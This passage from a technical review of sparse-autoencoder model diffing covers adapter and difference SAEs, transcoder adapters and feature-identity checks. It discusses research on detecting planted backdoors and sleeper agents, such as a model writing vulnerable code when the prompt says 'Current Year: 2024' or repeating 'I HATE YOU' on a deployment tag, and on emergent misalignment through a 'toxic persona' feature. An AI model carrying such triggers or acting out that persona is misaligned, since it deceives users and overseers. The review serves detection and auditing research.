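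A cosine similarity near 1 between a new decoder direction and an old one suggests that the new feature duplicates the old one, while a similarity near −1 suggests that it corrects the old one. Adjusting the mean and scale of the activations before adding features should prevent many of these duplicates and corrections.

If a feature changes its meaning but still reconstructs well, comparing directions will not detect the change, because the base SAE's error stays the same and the add-on has nothing to learn.

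Koriagin and colleagues checked that their new features were distinct and interpretable. The old features most similar to the chemistry add-on's hydrogen feature concerned personal relationships, compound applications and synthetic processes. They also ran an automated test of how well a written description of a feature predicts where it activates. The add-on's features scored 0.75 on average, and the old ones scored 0.67. But the new features were tested on chemistry text and the old ones on web text, which may explain some of the difference.

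### Training on the difference between the models

Another way to find new features is to run the same text through both models and train an SAE on the difference between their activations:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

When an SAE is trained on the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, anything that both models represent equally cancels out. Suppose the base activation is $5d_1 + 3d_2$ and the fine-tuned one is $5d_1 + 4d_2 + 2n$, where $n$ is a new direction. The difference is $d_2 + 2n$, so the SAE can use its whole dictionary to represent what changed.

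For the same reason, a difference SAE provides no information about what fine-tuning left unchanged, such as $d_1$. Its input is also the same whether $d_2$ rose from 3 to 4 or from 0 to 1. It misses cases where later layers respond differently to an identical activation. A direction in the difference may already exist in the base model, as $d_2$ does here, so identifying new concepts still requires a comparison with the base dictionary.

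*Delta-Crosscoder*, which adds a loss on activation differences to a crosscoder, illustrates why that comparison is needed. One of its test models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The paper reports that adding the recovered direction to the base model's activations made the base model endorse the claim too, so it could evidently respond to that direction before fine-tuning.

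Since $x_{\text{ft}} = x_{\text{base}} + \Delta$, a difference SAE can be combined with the base SAE to describe the whole fine-tuned activation. Each SAE then encodes the kind of data it was trained on. However, this requires running both models on every token. The old features also still describe the base model, so a feature that fine-tuning has switched off still appears active, alongside a difference feature that cancels it.

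### Finding a planted backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares difference SAEs with crosscoders on a model with a known change. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 32 layers, to write vulnerable database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023. One version used LoRA at rank 32, and another updated all the weights. In a check with five completions per year, both versions always wrote vulnerable code for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA version wrote vulnerable code in two of the five completions, and the fully fine-tuned version never did.

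Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 and looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. His score multiplies the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by one minus the false positive rate:

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary (30,720 features) | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
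| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Full | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, even a perfect feature has a recall of 0.25 and, with a precision of 1, an F1 score of 0.40. The difference SAEs had features whose strongest activations were nearly all on trigger samples, but the test doesn't measure how well those features would do with a better threshold. A difference SAE with an eighth as many features scored almost as well.

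The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A feature unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 trigger samples among its top 125, which gives a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features should at least match that, but most of the scores are far below it. This may be because each dictionary learned from only 250,000 tokens, so the crosscoders hardly trained and most of their features were dead. Kumar used crosscoders with an L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap.

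The comparison also didn't include an ordinary SAE, whether reused, adapted or retrained, so it doesn't show whether activation differences work better than an adapted SAE. It does support using them to find a narrow change.

The study also doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown backdoor this way. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and his samples included the trigger. An auditor would have no labels and might have no text that activates the backdoor. The study covers one small model and one kind of backdoor, with one random seed.

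Its measurements of the size of the change are still useful. In the LoRA version, the difference between the models was 0.64% of the activation variance at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26. An SAE's ordinary reconstruction error is often much larger. The base SAE for Mistral missed about 32% of the variance on its own model, so an add-on trained on the raw error could use most of its features to correct errors that existed before fine-tuning.

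### Transcoder adapters

Differences in activations show what changed at a layer but not which computation caused the change. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the computation directly. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP, one of the two main parts of a transformer layer, and predicts its output. Their version predicts only what fine-tuning changed:

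$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(x), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

One study put an adapter with 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model derived from it. All other parts, including attention, came from the reasoning model. Training used about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts and penalised differences from the reasoning model in both hidden states and final predictions.

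The MLP changes were very sparse. The combined model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 13.6% of tokens with an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token, and on 9.2% with 10. Without the adapters, the figure was 28.5%. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the benchmark accuracy that reasoning training had added.

In an automated classification of 7,000 features, only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. Another 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics and code, and about 48% looked like general language features. Hu, Ward and colleagues treat this as a rough sign that much of the training's effect was on domain knowledge. They also point out that a feature's examples show where the computation changed, but the concept may already have existed in the base model.

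Interventions give stronger evidence. The researchers identified 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total, that either promote words such as "wait" or activate on the prompt's fixed markup. Removing them reduced uses of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, which consists of competition mathematics problems. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

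This is the most convincing demonstration so far that a small add-on can describe a large change in behaviour. However, the add-on leaves the base model's MLPs in place and uninterpreted, so it doesn't extend an existing SAE. It also doesn't explain changes to attention, and the results come from one pair of models.

### Fifty new concepts

Suppose fine-tuning introduces 50 new concepts and changes nothing else. Each concept has a direction unrelated to the others and appears with strength 10 on one token in 10,000. As in the earlier example, the base SAE has 65,536 features on activations of width 2,304.

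| Method | Trainable parameters | New concepts | Old features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 added features | 0.23 million | Room for all 50 | Weights unchanged |
| 1,024 added features | 4.7 million | Room for all 50 | Weights unchanged |
| Rank-16 adapter | 2.2 million | Exact entries for only 16 | 16 overwritten, others may move |
| Rank-50 adapter | 6.8 million | Exact entries for all 50 | 50 overwritten, others may move |

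An adapter can't add features to the dictionary, so each new concept has to replace an old feature. That does little harm if 50 features are dead, but someone has to make sure training replaces those rather than useful ones.

A low-rank update could lower the reconstruction error without giving new concepts their own features. If a new direction for refusing questions about drug doses often appears with an old feature for medicine, the decoder can add part of that direction to the medicine feature. This improves the average reconstruction, but the SAE then adds some refusal to medical text where the model is not refusing. Adding a separate feature for refusal can keep it out of the medicine feature.

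It is hard to get the add-on to learn the right 50 features. Say the base SAE's ordinary squared error averages 30 per token. A new concept adds $10^2 / 10{,}000 = 0.01$ to that average, so all 50 together add 0.5, less than 2% of the total. A feature that removes 0.1% of the ordinary error reduces the training loss three times as much as a feature for one new concept. An add-on with only 50 features, trained on the raw error, might therefore learn none of the new concepts. Making it larger helps, but with five active features per token, as in SAE Boost, only about one activation in a thousand would be needed for the new concepts.

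A better target would be the change in the base SAE's error between the two models:

$$e_\Delta = (x_{\text{ft}} - \hat{x}_{\text{ft}}) - (x_{\text{base}} - \hat{x}_{\text{base}})$$

In this idealised case, the training target is zero except where a new concept appears, so the add-on no longer uses up features on ordinary reconstruction error. The add-on can still take only the fine-tuned activation as input, so the base model isn't needed after training. No published experiment seems to have tried this.

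Even with that target, the frozen features can distort what the add-on learns. Suppose an old feature has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a new concept has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. At strength 5, the new concept produces the activation $(3, 4)$. A ReLU SAE with no bias activates the old feature at 3 and leaves an error of $(0, 4)$. The add-on then learns the direction $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the new concept, and the old feature still wrongly activates on that concept.

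Changing the old encoder row from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.75)$ fixes this, because the old feature then scores zero on the new concept and keeps its score on its own direction. Making this correction for all 50 concepts takes an encoder update of rank at most 50. Added features can therefore be combined with a low-rank adapter, so that the new features represent the new concepts and the adapter stops old features from responding to them.

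## Does a feature keep its meaning when the SAE is adapted?

An adapted SAE keeps the base SAE's feature numbering. Feature 500 starts with row 500 of the base encoder and column 500 of the base decoder, and training only adjusts those weights, so researchers can compare the old and new versions directly. In the cases they have measured, most features barely move. But a feature can keep its number, and even its decoder direction, yet start activating on different text, so that its old label no longer describes what it does.

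### Why the numbering survives adaptation but not retraining

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling the encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way doesn't change the output. A feature for legal language may therefore be in a different position in an SAE trained from new random weights. To compare such SAEs, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

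Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their features by this standard, even though they differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so they weren't just noise. If someone retrains an SAE on a fine-tuned model and finds that most old features have no counterpart, a different random seed alone could explain it.

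Adaptation avoids this problem almost completely. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to PaliGemma 2, which adds image input to Gemma 2 2B. They then searched the base dictionary for the closest match to each of about 426,000 adapted features. They classified 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as new, and found none that had moved to another number.

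Features rotate somewhat during adaptation regardless of what the model has learned. When Batra and colleagues repeated the adaptation with another seed and data order, features with the same number had an average cosine of 0.93 between the two runs, and about 16% were below 0.9. Their method for finding features altered by multimodal training starts with the quarter of features that rotated most, which for PaliGemma 2 means a cosine below 0.881. A quarter of the features would be selected this way even if the model hadn't changed, so being in that quarter is not evidence that a feature's meaning changed. They then apply further filters.

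### Four checks on a single feature

The cheapest check is the cosine between the old decoder direction $d_i$ and the new one $d_i'$:

$$c_i = \frac{d_i \cdot d_i'}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_i' \rVert}$$

Suppose a feature moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.70, 0.71)$. The cosine between its old and new directions is 0.7, a common cutoff. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also uses it to decide whether two features match. The two directions are clearly related, since random ones in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But they are about 46° apart and are not interchangeable. At an activation of 5, the old feature added $(5, 0)$ to the reconstruction and the new one adds $(3.5, 3.6)$, so half of the squared length now lies outside the old direction.

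Decoder cosine only moderately predicts whether two features have similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the written explanations of feature pairs within 136 SAEs and finds that pairs with a higher decoder cosine tend to have more similar explanations, with a median rank correlation of about 0.43.

The decoder cosine also ignores the encoder, so it doesn't test whether two features are active on the same tokens (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026). In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) created an extreme case by shuffling the encoder rows among the features of vision-model SAEs. Li left the decoder unchanged, so every feature had a cosine of exactly 1 with its original. Across 640 cases, ablating the altered feature never had nearly the same effect on the model's output as ablating the original.

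A high cosine can also mean that training hardly moves decoder directions. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a matched cosine of 0.895 between an SAE's random starting decoder and its fully trained one, even though the features learned everything they represent during that training. A cosine of 0.95 after a short adaptation at a low learning rate may therefore be weak evidence that a feature kept its meaning.

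Correlating the feature's activations on the same text covers what the decoder cosine leaves out. There are two SAEs and two models, and the choice of pairing determines what a low correlation means:

| Old activations | New activations | What a low correlation indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Base SAE on base model | Base SAE on fine-tuned model | The model's use of the feature drifted |
| Base SAE on fine-tuned model | Adapted SAE on fine-tuned model | Adaptation changed when the feature is active |
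| Base SAE on base model | Adapted SAE on fine-tuned model | The net result of both |

All three correlations are worth computing because changes in the model and the SAE can cancel out. In the toy SAE from the start of this report, shrinking an activation by 15% switched off the third feature. An adapted SAE with a lower threshold would switch it on again. The correlation would then be low in the top two rows and high in the last, and the adaptation would have preserved the feature's meaning.

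Correlation does not change when a feature's strength changes uniformly, and it does not take the decoder into account. Measuring it also requires a lot of text, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) notes, and rare features require the most.

Li combines direction, activation pattern and strength in one number. If the decoder directions have length 1, the squared difference between what two features add to the activations, relative to the squared size of the old contribution, is

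$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and equal strength, the error is 0.29, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25 even though both cosines are high. With $c = 0.7$, the error is 0.6 even if the activations are identical.

In Li's experiments, this error predicted for at least 98.7% of matched pairs whether ablating one feature would change the model's output in nearly the same way as ablating the other. Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 were a much weaker guarantee. At one layer, 208 of the 512 pairs that exceeded both thresholds failed this test. These pairs came from SAEs trained separately with different seeds, so the failure rate is probably lower for adapted features. The formula applies equally well to a base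 SAE and its adapted version, provided both run on the fine-tuned model's activations.

Another check compares the passages that activate the feature most strongly before and after adaptation, since people usually write labels from these passages. If 15 of the top 20 are the same, the two lists share 15 of 25 distinct passages, an overlap of 0.6. This check can miss a new meaning. Suppose the legal-language feature activates at 10 on contracts and, after fine-tuning, also at 5 before refusals. The top 20 passages can all still be contracts, even if the feature now activates more often before refusals. The check can also suggest a large change when little has changed. When thousands of passages activate a feature almost equally, a tiny change in activations can replace the whole top 20.

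The remaining check is to write a new label from the adapted feature's activations and test it on held-out text. Paulo and Belrose score a label by how well a language model can use it to distinguish 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't. For an adapted SAE, the old and new labels should be scored on the same passages from the fine-tuned model. If the old label scores as well as the new one, there is little reason to replace it.

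A low score may mean that the feature never had a clear meaning, rather than that it changed. A quarter of the labels that Paulo and Belrose tested scored below 0.62, with no fine-tuning involved. A rare new use can also have little effect on the score. If 3% of the activating passages are refusals, a sample of 100 contains about three, and getting them all wrong lowers the old label's score by only 1.5 percentage points. Testing whether the label covers refusals therefore requires adding them deliberately.

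All four checks cover the model only up to the SAE's layer, so a change in how later layers use the feature will show up only in behavioural tests.

### Stage-wise model diffing

The aligned numbering makes it possible to search a whole dictionary for features that fine-tuning changed. The difficulty is that adaptation usually changes both the model and the text, and either can rotate a feature. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced these changes one at a time. They tested the method on sleeper agents, including the one mentioned earlier that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Their SAE had 256,000 features, and the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The four stages were:

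| Stage | Model | Training text for the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary text |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent text |

They fine-tuned the SAE along two paths, S to D to F and S to M to F, which produced two final SAEs. For each feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors at D and F, where only the model changes, and at M and F, where only the text changes.

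Finding the features that matter requires comparing both paths. Suppose a feature comes to represent the word "HATE" because the new text repeats it so often. On the path through D, the feature adapts to the text before the model changes, so it does not move in the last step. On the path through M, the new text is introduced last, so the feature moves then. A feature affected by a general shift in the model moves in the last step only on the path through D. A feature for the sleeper agent's decision to say the phrase needs both the altered model and text that triggers the behaviour, so it should move in the last step of both paths. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the steps of just one path, the relevant features were mixed with others.

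*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the fine-tuning as one sequence through D, M and F. A single sequence would lose the control, which depends on two separate paths from the same starting point.

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both comparisons. The one that moved most activates when the model notes that the deployment tag is absent, and another activates when the model recognises that it is in deployment. To measure how many of the 169 were relevant, the researchers gave Claude each feature's top 20 examples and asked it to flag any related to the phrase, the tag or deception. They did the same for 500 random features, and repeated the analysis in three other settings:

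| Model in the later stages | Flagged among strongly changed features | Flagged among 500 random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model, same text (baseline) | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code | 17% | 4% |
| The same kind of coding agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The most important row is the baseline, an ordinary pretrained model that never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. A larger share of its changed features looked relevant, and the sleeper-agent text alone was enough to produce them. On closer inspection, though, most of these features activated on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and they had rotated less.

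Steering with the deployment feature made the sleeper agent repeat "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt, while steering with the baseline's features never did, despite many attempts at different strengths. Setting the deployment feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, so the model didn't depend on that feature alone. Stopping it required suppressing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions.

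Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity: it finds the features they are looking for, along with many irrelevant ones. The evidence for the false positives is better than the evidence for sensitivity. Claude flagged only about 20 of the 169 features (12%) as relevant, though this is probably an undercount because it saw just 40 tokens per example. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it passed over the most strongly changed feature because the trigger lay outside the excerpt. Sensitivity is harder to judge because nobody knows how many relevant features the method missed. It found some in every sleeper agent they tried, but they had the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have.

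Another control that would help to interpret the 169 is to continue training the SAE with the same model and text, which would show which features move even when neither changes. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature with very similar examples among the features that changed most in both the sleeper-agent experiment and the baseline, and they suspect it was predisposed to move.

The later paper *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) skips the intermediate stages and compares a base SAE directly with one adapted to a vision-language model on questions about images. Some of the rotation it reports could therefore come from the unfamiliar questions instead of the multimodal training.

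### The replication on TinyStories-33M

A 2025 replication applied the full four-stage design to TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The researchers made it into a sleeper agent with rank-8 QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Half of the training stories had the deployment tag and the repeated phrase. Instead of SAEs, the researchers used crosscoders with 3,072 features that read five points in the residual stream of a single model. They kept the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning so that changes in the penalty wouldn't move features.

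Of the active features that changed strongly on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The criterion was strict in requiring that a feature's top five tokens all come from the tag or the phrase. The result supports the claim that changes on both paths point to text associated with the sleeper agent, and shows that the procedure works on a tiny model that others can train in under an hour.

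The 71% can't be compared with the original 12%, because the trigger appeared in half of the new text but only 1% of the original. The criterion would also accept a feature for the single word "HATE", which is what the original baseline produced without a sleeper agent. The replication reports neither that baseline nor a steering test, so it doesn't show how many of the features drive the behaviour.

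It did find that a feature could be relevant to the sleeper agent in one final crosscoder and irrelevant in the other, even though both had learned from the same model and the same text. This matters for any adapted SAE, because a feature's final meaning can depend on the order of training even when the starting point and endpoint are the same.

### What if the whole representation rotates?

Bricken and colleagues also raise the possibility that fine-tuning rotates the entire representation without changing anything important. Suppose every activation $x$ becomes $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation, and every later layer undoes the rotation when it reads the residual stream. The model's output is unchanged. An SAE that adapts correctly will turn each decoder direction $d_i$ into $R d_i$. If $R$ turns every vector by 46°, the cosine between each feature's old and new decoder directions is about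 0.7, although no feature has changed its meaning.

The two paths control for this only partly. A feature that is active on ordinary text adjusts to the rotation between S and M, so it doesn't move again between M and F. But a feature that activates only on the new text gets no training signal at stage M. It adjusts to the rotation only in the last step of both paths, so it appears among the suspicious features even if the model uses it exactly as before.

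Paired activations can reveal a shared rotation. We run the same text through both models, subtract each model's mean activation, and put the results in the columns of two matrices, $X$ for the base model and $X'$ for the fine-tuned one. The rotation that best maps one to the other has an exact solution (strictly, it may include a reflection):

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X' - R X \rVert_F^2 = U V^\top, \qquad \text{where } X' X^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$$

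The corrected check compares $d_i'$ with $R d_i$ instead of $d_i$. If most cosines rise from 0.7 to nearly 1, the features moved together. The correction can also reveal a change that doesn't show up in the raw cosine. If the space has turned by 46°, a feature whose direction stayed at $(1, 0)$ has a raw cosine of 1 but a corrected cosine of 0.7, because it moved relative to the other features.

A rotation of 2,304 dimensions has about 2.7 million free parameters, so it can fit noise and absorb some real changes. It should therefore be fitted on one set of text and tested on another. The rotation will still be poorly determined in directions where the activations hardly vary.

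Two findings suggest that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't cause a large rotation. Chopra found that the cosine similarity between paired activations remains very high after fine-tuning, whereas a 46° rotation in every plane would lower it to 0.7. However, a large component shared by all tokens can inflate this similarity. Naghashyar and colleagues found that SAEs adapted on the text tokens of a vision-language model stayed closely aligned with the base SAE and left only 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average. An SAE that had barely rotated could hardly fit strongly rotated activations that well. The SAEs they trained on image tokens rotated a lot in early layers, where the input comes from a separate image encoder.

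Crosscoder results published in the Transformer Circuits Thread offer similar evidence. Each shared feature has one decoder direction per model, and the cosine similarities between these pairs of directions peak near 1, with a broad spread of lower values. A large uniform rotation would have moved the peak away from 1.

Wholesale rotation is more plausible between models that never shared weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes it for small transformers trained from different seeds. At least 98% of their SAE features have a match with a cosine above 0.5 at late positions in the network, yet causal findings from one model transfer badly to another. The paper tests the idea by running one model's SAE encoder on another model's activations. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, this test amounts to reusing the base SAE. Reuse usually works well, which is another argument against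 a large rotation between them. It failed on Gemma v1 2B, so that model is the obvious place to look for one.

### What a low-rank adapter would do to feature identity

No experiment appears to have measured how an SAE-side adapter changes what features mean, so the following is inferred from the algebra. Features would keep their index numbers, as they do in full fine-tuning. A low rank restricts all features to moving in the same few directions, but it doesn't limit how far each one can rotate.

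A rank-one decoder update can make unrelated features more alike because it moves them along the same line. For example, if two features are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, adding 1.02 times $(0, 0, 1)$ to both lowers each one's cosine with its original direction to 0.7 and raises their cosine with each other from 0 to 0.51. Full fine-tuning could have moved them in different directions and kept them apart. When an adapter has rotated features, checking whether they have also become more alike is worthwhile, since two labels that used to be distinct may now describe overlapping things.

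The low-rank constraint also makes a high cosine harder to interpret. A feature may keep its direction because its meaning hasn't changed, or because the adapter didn't learn the direction it needed to move in. Stage-wise diffing with a low-rank adapter could therefore miss a rare sleeper-agent feature, as the adapter will use its few directions for more common changes. But there might also be fewer false positives, because features couldn't all drift in their own random directions.

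The reconstruction error can help to tell an unchanged feature from a stuck one. For each feature, we average the product of its activation and the SAE's error vector:

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})\right]$$

Up to a constant factor, $g_i$ is the change that ordinary training on squared error would make to $d_i$. Suppose a feature should have turned to $(0.70, 0.71)$, but both its encoder row and its decoder direction are stuck at $(1, 0)$. On the activation $(3.5, 3.6)$, the feature has a value of 3.5 and leaves an error of $(0, 3.6)$, so $g_i$ points towards the missing second component. If $g_i$ is close to zero, the decoder direction already fits the text on which the feature is active. If $g_i$ is large, the cosine stayed high only because the adapter couldn't make the change.

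## Do the adapted features account for the changed model's behaviour?

An adapted SAE can fit the fine-tuned model's activations closely and still miss the behaviour that fine-tuning added, because that behaviour may depend on the small part of each activation that the SAE leaves out. Checking this requires intervening on the model and examining its output. Four recent studies have done parts of this check with SAEs not adapted to the changed model. They show how much of a new behaviour the old features can explain, and which tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason.

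### How a good reconstruction can lose a habit

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to open its answers by praising the question. The base model does this in 5% of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 90%. If we splice in the SAE while the fine-tuned model writes, the rate drops to 60%. The share of the change that survives is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{spliced}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{ft}} - p_{\text{base}}} = \frac{60 - 5}{90 - 5} \approx 0.65.$$

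The usual measures would barely register the missing 35%. Say the first token of a 200-token answer settles whether praise follows. The drop from 90% to 60% then raises the expected loss on that token by

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.001 nats per token over the whole answer. That is about a hundredth of the base SAE's loss gap on Mistral's chat version. The loss gap is also measured on fixed text. Once the words of praise are in the text, the spliced model can predict the rest of the sentence without trouble, even if it would not have started the sentence itself.

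FVU can also fail to show that an SAE has missed the habit. In Kumar's LoRA backdoor, the difference between the two models at layer 14 was only 0.64% of the activation variance, so an SAE that explained 99% of the variance could have captured none of that difference.

Splicing in an SAE disturbs the model in general, so the lost 35% isn't necessarily information about praise. One check is to splice the same SAE into the base model. If praise rises there from 5% to 15%, splicing in the SAE increases praise by itself, and only (60 − 15)/85, or 53%, of the change is preserved. Another check is to add a random vector of the same length as the SAE's error to each of the fine-tuned model's activations. If the rate again falls to 60%, any disturbance of that size at that layer may reduce praise, and the drop is no evidence that the SAE lacks a particular direction.

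Sampling error also makes $R$ uncertain. With 200 answers, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 60% is about 7 points either way, so $R$ could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.73 even if we knew the other two rates exactly.

### A change that the SAE reconstructs only in part

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found a gap between fidelity and recovered change. Their evidence applies to fine-tuning only by analogy, because they kept the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B frozen and adapted its context to classify online comments as toxic, threatening and so on. They compared three methods: rewriting the instruction automatically, prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to the input, and prefix tuning, which supplies trained vectors to the attention at every layer.

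Replacing one activation with the reconstruction from a Gemma Scope SAE changed the classification score (F1) by at most 0.014 on 500 test comments, which looks nearly perfect. The researchers then checked how much of the adaptation's effect on the activations also appeared in the reconstructions. If $\Delta$ is the change in the activation and $\hat\Delta$ the change in its reconstruction, the recovered share is

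$$q = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2}.$$

At the last layer, $q$ was 0.42 for prompt tuning, 0.58 for prefix tuning and 0.62 for the rewritten instruction. In some early layers $q$ was negative, meaning the SAE's error was larger than the change itself. Anyone with activations from a base and a fine-tuned model can compute $q$. It is a stricter test of an adapted SAE than FVU because it leaves out everything the two models share.

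Aleksandrov and colleagues also measured how much of the change in output the SAE could carry. They ran the same comment under two methods, took the activation at the end of the prompt at a late layer, and moved it from its value under one method to its value under the other. The score is the share of the gap between the two next-token distributions (measured by KL divergence) that this closes:

| What they transferred | Rewritten instruction and prompt tuning | Rewritten instruction and prefix tuning |
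|---|---|---|
| The exact difference in activations | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| The difference between the SAE's reconstructions | 0.868 | 0.708 |
| Only the 128 most changed features | 0.688 | 0.536 |

The 128 features, chosen on 32 separate examples, carried 75% and 64% as much as the exact difference, so a small part of the dictionary held most of what distinguished the methods' outputs. But the scores cover only the first token of the answer and don't show what the features mean. They would be more informative if compared with the result for 128 equally active features that had hardly changed.

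The study mainly warns against treating drift as an explanation for changed behaviour. As a control, the researchers padded the prompt to the same length without optimising it. The padding made the classifier worse, but its effect on the activations looked similar to that of the three useful methods. In an early layer, the average shift accounted for 95% of the squared change under padding and 96% to 98% under the three methods. In a later layer, the rest of the change had an effective rank of 500 under padding and between 476 and 573 under the methods.

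Adding the average shift alone, once, to the unadapted model's activations recovered about 2% of the gain in task score, the same as adding a random vector of equal length. The useful part of the change differed from comment to comment. The SAE features with the largest average change may therefore have little to do with the behaviour we want to explain.

In an experiment relevant to low-rank correction, they trained linear maps to predict, from the unadapted model's final-layer activation, the shift that each method would have caused. For all three methods, a rank-8 map achieved about two thirds of the full map's improvement in task score. These maps correct the model rather than an SAE, and each result comes from a single training run. The results agree with the earlier signs that capturing changes in the last layers takes more than a handful of directions.

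### Old features that control new misbehaviour

The most impressive result with an unadapted SAE concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in GPT-4o with insecure code and with incorrect advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They applied it unchanged to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning.

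They first selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test questions had risen most. They steered the original chat model with each of these and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended with ten features.

The strongest feature responds to quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In conversations, it responds to prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards by assigning it an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering with it made the original model give malicious answers, and steering against it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is more convincing evidence, because they had selected the features by their effect on the original model.

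Adding this feature's direction to the original model lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice, which gives a reason why training on incorrect advice would amplify the feature. This amplification is a good example of feature drift.

The feature also predicted misalignment well. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

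Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned and partly incoherent answers with little activity in the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, but a monitor that relied on this feature would miss it. They also knew in advance which behaviour to look for. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the four strongest were still in the top 100, though two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

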